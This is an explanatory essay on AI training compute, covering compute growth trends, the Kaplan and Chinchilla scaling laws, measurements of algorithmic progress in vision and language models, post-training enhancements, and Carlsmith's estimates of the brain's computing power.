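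Larger samples show a similar but less extreme trend. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months, and that most of this growth came from higher spending. For leading models, it attributes about 40% of the growth to more chips and, since 2018, about a third to longer runs, which would leave roughly a quarter for faster chips. The number of chips could not keep growing as fast as it had between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that it took another eight years to get from 800 processors to the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

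Using more chips is also an engineering problem. The usual method gives each chip a different share of the examples and then combines the results, but beyond a certain number of chips, each added chip helps less. OpenAI credits the growth of 2016 and 2017 to ways around this limit, such as much larger batches of examples, faster connections between chips, and methods like architecture search that consist of many separate jobs. Very large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers also have to divide the network itself. Sevilla and colleagues suggest this difficulty as one reason the large-scale trend was slower than the regular one. Another possible reason is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, and some companies may not have published their largest models.

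Cost estimates for individual training runs are unreliable. Sevilla and colleagues collected figures of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The AlphaGo Zero figure is several times OpenAI's estimate of the purchase price of the hardware for such a run, and GPT-3 supposedly cost about an eighth as much as AlphaGo Zero despite using more compute. These figures show only that companies were willing to spend millions of dollars on one system.

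### Why developers kept paying

Publicity explains some of the early spending. AlphaGo and AlphaStar drew worldwide attention, whereas OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. Many researchers had also come to believe that more compute would keep producing better systems. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), gave the best-known argument for this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawing on the history of AI research.

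Sutton wrote that researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, because the computing power available during one project is roughly fixed. Over a somewhat longer period, computation gets much cheaper, and general methods that can use any amount of it overtake these programs. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. In chess, massive search beat Kasparov while most computer-chess researchers were working on programs that used human understanding of the game. Search also won in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. Speech recognition moved from knowledge of words and the vocal tract to statistics and then to neural networks, and computer vision researchers dropped hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers' own insights had lost to brute computation.

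The roboticist Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. The blog post *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarises his main objection, which was that none of these successes came from search and learning alone. People had to design the networks, and they needed a lot of ingenuity to make learning work at all. Sutton's own example of vision supports Brooks. Sutton wrote that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, builds in the human knowledge that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner.

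I think Brooks's and Sutton's positions are closer than they sound. Brooks is right that compute was useless without good designs, and the clearest case is the transformer, which people invented with modest compute. But these designs contain very general knowledge, and much less of it than the systems they replaced. Kaplan and colleagues found that even the proportions of a transformer hardly matter. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. Sutton's argument has a gap, because it relies on computation getting cheaper, while most of the growth after 2012 came from spending more, and a company that increases its budget a thousandfold once cannot do so every decade.

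Growing compute does not by itself show that AI is advancing quickly, because a field may need ever more input just to keep advancing at the same rate. AI Impacts warned against reading OpenAI's trend as evidence that dramatically more capable systems would arrive soon. It compared the trend with the pharmaceutical industry, where research spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new drugs has stayed about the same. To justify larger training runs, developers had to know how much the extra compute would improve a model.

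### How to spend a compute budget

Kaplan and colleagues supplied such an estimate in 2020, when they worked at OpenAI. Besides the law for model size, they fitted one for the amount of training data and one for training compute:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

D is in tokens and C in FLOP, and each law holds when nothing else limits the model. The second also assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. On this they reached a firm conclusion:

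N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens, because larger models learn more from each token and so need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that favoring model size looks odd at first, because the exponent for data (0.095) is larger than the one for parameters (0.076).

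"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. If training data grows much more slowly than compute, the loss predicted by the compute law eventually falls below what the data law allows. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10^4 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. A few months later, GPT-3 was trained with about a third of that compute.

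Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens) on 1.1, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) on 0.5.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a curve with a clear lowest point. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

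L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the unavoidable loss. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. For Gopher these two terms are 0.05 and 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from a lack of data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about the same compute, but its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94.

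The first two methods imply that parameters and data should grow equally, each with about the square root of compute. The best ratio is then roughly 20 tokens per parameter at every budget, and the 6ND rule becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 N²

For GPT-3's compute, this gives a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. That is less than a third of GPT-3's size and more than three times its data.

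Hoffmann and colleagues then trained the 70-billion-parameter model and called it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. This is only one pair of large models, and they also differed in other ways, including Chinchilla's improved training algorithm and slightly different mixture of data. A smaller test was better controlled. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model size of 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 2.9 billion. The team trained a model of about each size with the same settings, and the smaller one had the lower loss.

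Kaplan and colleagues had got a different answer partly because of how they scheduled training. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and this works best if the reduction ends when the training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and took the results of shorter runs from partway through it. This made the shorter runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Most of the models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size grows faster with budget among small models than among large ones.

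The ratio of 20 is uncertain. The fitted formula favours more data than the other two methods. For Gopher's budget, it gives a model of about 40 billion parameters, trained on about 60 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues reported extremely narrow error ranges for this fit, with an exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which reconstructed part of their data, disputes those ranges. But 1 or 2 tokens per parameter was far too few by any of these estimates. Developers had spent two years making models larger, when smaller models trained on more data would have performed better for the same money and been cheaper to run.

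## Measuring how much algorithms improve, 2013 to 2024

Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is an example of algorithmic progress, because models trained by it reach the same loss with less compute. Ho and colleagues calculate that switching to it from Kaplan's rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models. Methods improve through many such changes, and nobody tests most of them separately, so several researchers have tried to measure their combined effect over a number of years.

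### Software against hardware in older fields

Grace (2013) wanted to know how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on software. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, she studied fields where progress was easy to measure: game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial planning problems, machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

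SAT gives the cleanest measurement, because the organisers of a regular contest publish each program's time on each problem, and used the same computers in 2007 and 2009 and similar ones in 2011. On problems that came up in two contests in a row, the best time fell by 35% on average over two years, or 19% a year. At that rate, programs take more than three years to double in speed. The best times fell by 24% a year on problems that had taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second.

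Chess required more guesswork because the programs ran on ever faster machines as they improved. Over four decades, they gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Grace estimated how many points the faster hardware would have added and credited the rest to software. Estimates of the hardware effect vary widely, and one implies almost no software progress between 1978 and 1989, which she thought implausible. Her best evidence that software mattered was that Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, rates about 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1 on equivalent hardware. She judged the data consistent with hardware explaining about half of all progress. In factoring, she could not separate the effects of hardware and software. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power grew 10,000-fold.

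The main weakness is the choice of fields. People collect records where progress is fast, and Grace advised readers to treat many of the figures as optimistic. The fastest progress she reported was in mixed integer programming, a family of planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Some programs for it roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware, but the figures come from a benchmark whose designer ran a company that sells such programs. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covered a much broader sample of more than 100 families of algorithms. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, many families stagnated, and 30 to 43% improved faster than Moore's law on problems of moderate size. There is therefore no general rate of algorithmic progress to apply to AI. For machine learning, Grace reported progress in percentage accuracy, which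 does not show how much compute a better method saves.

### Retraining image classifiers

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured the saving in compute at a fixed level of accuracy. Both researchers worked at OpenAI, and Hernandez had co-written its 2018 analysis of training compute. They took public code for well-known image classifiers, trained each network on ImageNet, and counted the compute it used to match AlexNet's "top-5" accuracy of 79.1%, the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. For EfficientNet, the most efficient network, they got the figures from its developers.

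The compute is the number of passes through the images, times the operations per image, times the 1.28 million images, times 3 to include the backward pass. These are the networks that held the record for efficiency:

| Network | Passes needed | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Saving relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
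| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The paper's arithmetic is sound. AlexNet needs 90 × 0.77 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 3 ≈ 2.66 × 10^17 multiply-adds, and EfficientNet needs 6.0 × 10^15, which is 44 times less. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, close to OpenAI's earlier estimate of 4.9 × 10^17. The paper's appendix labels the totals as teraFLOP/s-days, which would make them 86 times too large, but this does not affect the ratio. A factor of 44 is 5.46 halvings, or one every 15.4 months over seven years, which the paper gives as 16.

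Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11, over the same seven years. The gain from better methods was therefore four times as large, and the two together would have made it about 500 times cheaper to train a network as good as AlexNet. But at the faster rate Nordhaus measured for price-performance from 1980 to 2006, a dollar would have bought about 90 times as much computation after seven years. Algorithms appear to have improved faster than hardware in this comparison partly because hardware progress had slowed.

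The factor of 44 also depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes and needed another 28 to gain the last 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the saving would have been 30-fold, or a halving every 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' training adjustments shrink smoothly, rather than in sudden steps as in the standard code. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 but barely changed the networks' final accuracy.

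Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. The transformer matched Seq2Seq, a translation system from three years earlier, with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months. In Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero about a year later with 8 times less. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its program to the same skill within two months using 5 times less compute, though part of the original amount was needed because the game changed during training. The Go and Dota comparisons each follow one team over a short time, so they are weak evidence of the rate a whole field can sustain.

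Hernandez and Brown thought that 44 was probably an underestimate, because their count starts with AlexNet and leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Older methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach 79.1%, if they could have reached it at all. This is reasonable, but it also shows that the answer depends on where the measurement starts. They also multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI had reported, and estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million times. The estimate is speculative, as they said, because the 25 comes from classifying photographs and the 300,000 from a program that played Go. The ImageNet result still became a standard reference, and Ajeya Cotra used a longer halving time based on it in her forecast of when AI might match people.

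### A statistical model of progress in vision

Matching a single level of accuracy uses only a few networks and ignores how well they do at any other level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted one formula to published results, starting from a collection of 124 ImageNet models. It has this form:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

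D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, and a shortage of either limits accuracy. Both are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The formula then gives AlexNet an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, on the first guess, close to the true figure of about 63%.

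The coefficients for the year measure algorithmic progress. Halving the compute lowers C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better methods raise C by 0.159 each year, so they make up for that loss in 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and found an average halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. That interval corresponds to the compute needed falling by a factor of between 1.4 and 10 each year.

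Nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference to Hernandez and Brown's low target, AlexNet's accuracy. Early networks could reach it with only moderately more compute, but might need almost unlimited compute to match the best modern networks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, for 80% every 6.7 months, and for 88% every 0.7 months. They also suggest that Hernandez and Brown missed gains from faster software libraries, because the old networks ran on the new libraries too. This reason seems weak, since both teams counted operations, and a faster library does the same operations in less time.

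The formula can also divide the credit for progress between algorithms, compute and data. Each one's share depends on the order in which they are upgraded, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six possible orders, a technique from game theory known as Shapley values. Algorithms got 25 to 71% of the credit, compute about 30 to 55%, and data 10 to 30% where it had grown. The share for algorithms was highest in the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, an early successor, and lower for later pairs of models, as companies trained with far more compute and images.

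The data can barely support a formula with this many coefficients. Quite different sets of values fit almost equally well, and in 2 to 5% of the resamples the fit jumped from one set to another. Erdil and Besiroglu had to build in a preference for small coefficients to keep the values realistic. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because the data could not show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

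### The same method for language models

Both authors then worked on Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models. The group collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested another 25 itself. It kept the 231 with a known size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on one of three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. The models date from 2012 to 2023. For the main analysis, the group used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

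The formula extends the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

As before, E is the unavoidable loss, and the other two terms are the losses from too few parameters and too little data. The two exponential factors are new. Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference date, so a and b measure how quickly these two losses shrink over time when N and D stay the same. The group set E to zero in most fits because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and reported that this hardly changed the result.

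A shrinking loss term has the same effect as a larger model or more data. The effective number of parameters doubles every (α / a) × ln 2 years, and the effective amount of data every (β / b) × ln 2 years. Compute is about 6ND, so the two gains multiply, and their doubling times combine as

1 / T_compute = 1 / T_parameters + 1 / T_data

If efficiency doubled every 24 months for parameters and every 12 months for data, for example, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

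The group tried about 90 variants of the formula. It tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others, and the preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation. The results differ between the first version of the paper and the later conference version:

| Months for the compute needed to halve | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
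| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Figure in the abstract | about 8 (5 to 14) | about 8 (2 to 22) |

The interval widened only moderately in the pooled row, which compares like with like. The abstracts make the uncertainty look as if it had doubled because they quote different rows. The first gives the interval for the preferred formula, and the second gives the interval for the pool, which also includes doubt about which formula is right. The conference version is inconsistent about whether the pooled interval covers 90% or 95%. Epoch AI, where most of the group worked, attributes the wider interval to updated data, but this can explain only part of the change in the abstract. It also reports that Parker Whitfill, a researcher outside the group, found a bug in the code, but that this did not change the numbers very much.

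The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because nobody knows the right formula, but it allows a yearly saving in compute of anything from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end, and direct comparisons suggest a rate closer to the slow end. They looked for later models that matched the loss of Nvidia's Megatron-LM and found that the compute needed had halved every 11.7 months. For a second reference model, it had halved every 16.6 months. Each comparison uses only a handful of models, so neither rules out the estimate of eight months, but both suggest that it may be too fast.

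### How much credit goes to scale

Over the ten years from the start of 2014 to the end of 2023, a halving every 8.4 months compounds to a factor of about 20,000. Ho and colleagues give 22,000 and compare it with the growth of training compute, which doubled about every six months and so increased a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, extra compute accounts for 58% of that increase and better algorithms for 42%.

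Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold efficiency gain. The data contain no pair of models with even a 10,000-fold difference in the compute needed for the same loss. The early models were small, so there is no old model trained with a lot of compute to compare with a new one that needed far less. The group warns that its results are not good evidence that one could now train a tiny model to match a very large one.

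Shapley values attribute a smaller share of the improvement in loss to algorithms, 5 to 40%, and the rest to larger models and more data. In the conference version, better algorithms account for about 24% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The share fell because spending on compute rose so quickly, even though algorithmic progress did not slow.

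The transformer alone was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 10 (90% interval 4 to 35), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. This is much less than the factor of 61 that Hernandez and Brown found for translation, which shows how strongly such figures depend on the task. The estimate of 10 may also be too low, because transformers made it practical to train on far more compute than earlier designs could use, and the analysis attributes the gains from that extra compute to scale rather than to the transformer.

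In the fit, almost all of the algorithmic progress also comes from better use of data, and almost none from better use of parameters. This would be consistent with the view that cleaner and better-chosen training text was behind much of the progress, since the formula does not separate better data from better use of the same data. But Epoch AI has since called the result weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

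### Gains added after training

All these studies measure how efficiently a developer can train a model from scratch. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at what developers can add afterwards. They divided these additions into five kinds:

- tool use, such as teaching a model to use a web browser
- prompting methods, such as asking it to reason step by step
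- scaffolding, which means software that runs the model repeatedly and passes its output from one step to the next
- solution selection, which means producing several answers and picking the best
- data generation, which means producing new examples for further training

These improvements help with different tasks, so the team converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the original training compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit. Most gains were larger than 5, and some were larger than 20. When an improvement required further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Many people other than a model's developer can afford that, which makes such improvements harder to govern.

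The factors are rough. The team ran no experiments and relied on published results, each on a test that suited the method. The factors also can't be multiplied across tests, so a 20-fold gain on one and a 5-fold gain on another do not make a 100-fold gain on either. Some methods need more compute when the model is used. For example, a model that writes 100 answers and picks the best uses about 100 times as much compute on every question. The gains are listed separately, without a yearly rate, so they can't simply be added to the estimates for training, though they do show that those estimates leave out large gains.

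### Old tests, small samples and parallel curves

Every study of neural networks described here depends on benchmarks that stayed in use for years, because results can only be compared on the same test. Over that time, researchers tune their methods to the test, and what people want from AI changes. A low loss on Wikipedia text, for example, does not show whether a model can write a working program. Ho and colleagues also found that papers processed the test texts differently. Researchers may have moved over time to procedures that made their results look better, but Ho and colleagues think the measured gains are too large for this to explain.

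The samples are small, and developers usually adopted new methods at the same time as they increased compute, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate their effects. The formulas for vision and language also treat all models from a given date as equally advanced, although some laboratories have better methods and data than others.

The most important shared assumption is that the curves of old and new methods run parallel, so that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. This holds for some improvements but not others. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the problem to processing a list of N items with two methods, one whose steps grow in proportion to N and one whose steps grow in proportion to N². The first is always faster on long lists, but if it needs a lot of preparation, the second is faster on short ones. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy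 in which the transformer, one of the field's most important innovations, gave no benefit at small scale. He gave a small transformer the same compute as an image-recognition network from 1989 and got poor results.

Ho and colleagues knew of this problem and tried formulas in which the exponents α and β could change over time, so that newer methods would gain more from scale. These predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred formula did. The data could not show whether the gains grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* studied this question with experiments in 2025.

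## Four ways to estimate the computing power of a brain, 2020

Comparing machines with people requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, which studies of training compute and algorithmic progress don't provide. Older estimates ranged from about 10^12 operations a second to 10^43, the highest figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the fullest attempt to evaluate them in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra needed the result for a forecast, because the compute required to train a model depends on the compute required to run it.

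Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warned that his experts were not a representative sample. He thought the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

### How much would be enough

The report estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. One example is reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week as well as an average reviewer would. The estimate considers only inputs and outputs, so it leaves out consciousness. It also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which in practice is often the harder problem.

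Carlsmith avoids asking how many FLOP/s the brain "equals", and explains why with an analogy to a bridge. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge there, but a better design might need far fewer. If the bridge is made of steel instead, the number of bricks it "equals" has no clear meaning, though one can still work out how many bricks would do the same job. Similarly, studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough to do what the brain does, but can't easily show that a smaller amount is too little.

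### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's signalling. Whatever happens inside a neuron affects behaviour only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation is short:

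(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which used 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith bases it mainly on the brain's energy use. Lennie (2003) calculated that the energy supply limits neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to an average of about 0.16 spikes a second, and that a rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. Several of the experts used rates of 1 to 10, and an average of 10 would raise the top of the range tenfold.

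In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The allowance of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. Sarpeshkar (2010), for example, budgets 40 FLOP for how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

Each neuron also has to "decide" when to fire. Neuroscientists have models of this step with very different amounts of detail:

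| Model of a neuron | Computation per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns with two equations | 13 FLOP per millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents behind a spike | 120 FLOP per 0.1 millisecond | about 10^17 |

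This range matches the one for synapses, although the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons. They match because Carlsmith updates each neuron at every time step, but each synapse only when a spike arrives. If synapses also needed an update every millisecond, they would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Sandberg and Bostrom counted by time steps, which helps explain why their figure for a network of spiking neurons was 10^18. Carlsmith's choice is reasonable if a synapse does nothing between spikes, but harder to defend if chemical changes inside the synapse continue after the spike and affect what the brain learns.

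Learning is one of the largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, in addition to the compute for signalling. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. He estimates that gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, would double the compute needed to run the brain's network. It would triple under the count behind the 6ND rule, but the difference hardly matters in a range this wide. Many lasting changes in the brain are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappeared or formed over two weeks.

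The estimate includes no extra computation for several other kinds of signalling. Neurons release chemicals, such as neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding tissue, and their electric fields slightly affect their neighbours. Non-neuronal cells called glia also respond to nearby activity and can influence it. Carlsmith accepts that some of these processes matter for behaviour, but argues that imitating them would take little extra computation because most are slow, rare or too imprecise to carry separate messages to individual cells. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy.

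This argument is weakest for electrical synapses, direct connections that pass current between cells in a fraction of a millisecond. A model might have to update them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each would need 1,000 updates a second, as many as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike a second. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor.

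### Evidence for higher and lower figures

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from an attempt to imitate a single neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the cortex whose many branches, called dendrites, receive signals from other cells. They then trained an artificial network to predict the simulation's voltage and the timing of each spike to the millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and predicted the spikes almost perfectly.

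Carlsmith calculated what this network costs to run. For each simulated millisecond, the layers need:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million multiply-adds

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-adds

Together that is roughly 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons it comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range. Almost all the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect lasts unusually long and depends on the local voltage. After Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors' effect from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

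The result shows that a neuron's response can be complicated, but it doesn't show that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper limit, since a smaller one might do as well. The brain may also not depend on the exact timing of every spike. Carlsmith points out that people use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, so the difficulty of predicting something doesn't measure its usefulness as a computer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a real neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If a neuron could learn to do this, the case for high figures would become much stronger.

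Other evidence suggests that even 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is more than enough. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by using many of them to represent the same quantity. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. A digital computer doesn't have this noise, so it might store ten numbers instead of simulating each neuron. Nobody knows how to do this for the whole brain, but if it works, it could greatly reduce the computation needed.

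Carlsmith also applies the mechanistic method to a machine whose speed is known. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Estimates based on synapses could be too high for the same reason, though a model at the wrong level of detail could also be too simple to work. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones.

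### Scaling up from vision

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computing power required to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. His estimate of 10^9 calculations a second for the retina covers only the detection of edges and motion, but neuroscientists have since found that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

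Newer estimates come from networks that predict the spikes the retina sends to the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained one on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the actual responses, compared with 0.8 between the retina's own repeated responses. Running the network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, mostly for a first layer that all the predicted cells share. The computation per cell is therefore about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s in a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, but only 10^7 FLOP/s if the same network can predict the responses of 2,500 cells. Carlsmith uses the lower figure. At that rate, simulating the whole retina, with its million output cells, takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A network by Batty and colleagues (2017), trained on primate cells, gives an estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s.

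Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses. Moravec's figure therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, and the newer networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence, since the networks may use far more computation than the retina's job requires. Networks that classify photographs process larger images, in colour, with a similar amount of computation.

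Those image classifiers provide another starting point. EfficientNet-B2, a larger relative of the network that matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, takes about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To get from there to the whole brain, Carlsmith needs two more numbers: how much computation it would take to classify images as well as a person does, and what share of the brain's capacity the task occupies. In his middle case, the computation rises 100-fold and the task occupies 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain:

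10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

His full range is 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This overlaps with the mechanistic estimate, but he calls his values for the two extra numbers "very made-up". The visual cortex also does much more than name objects. For instance, it responds to an animal's own movements and fills in gaps in what the eyes see.

### Energy and communication

The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of energy as heat, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

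20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Ordinary computer arithmetic also erases bits. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of Carlsmith's full report, converts the energy limit on erasing bits into 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply. The limit falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation works on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10^19 FLOP/s with the multiplication circuits of today's chips.

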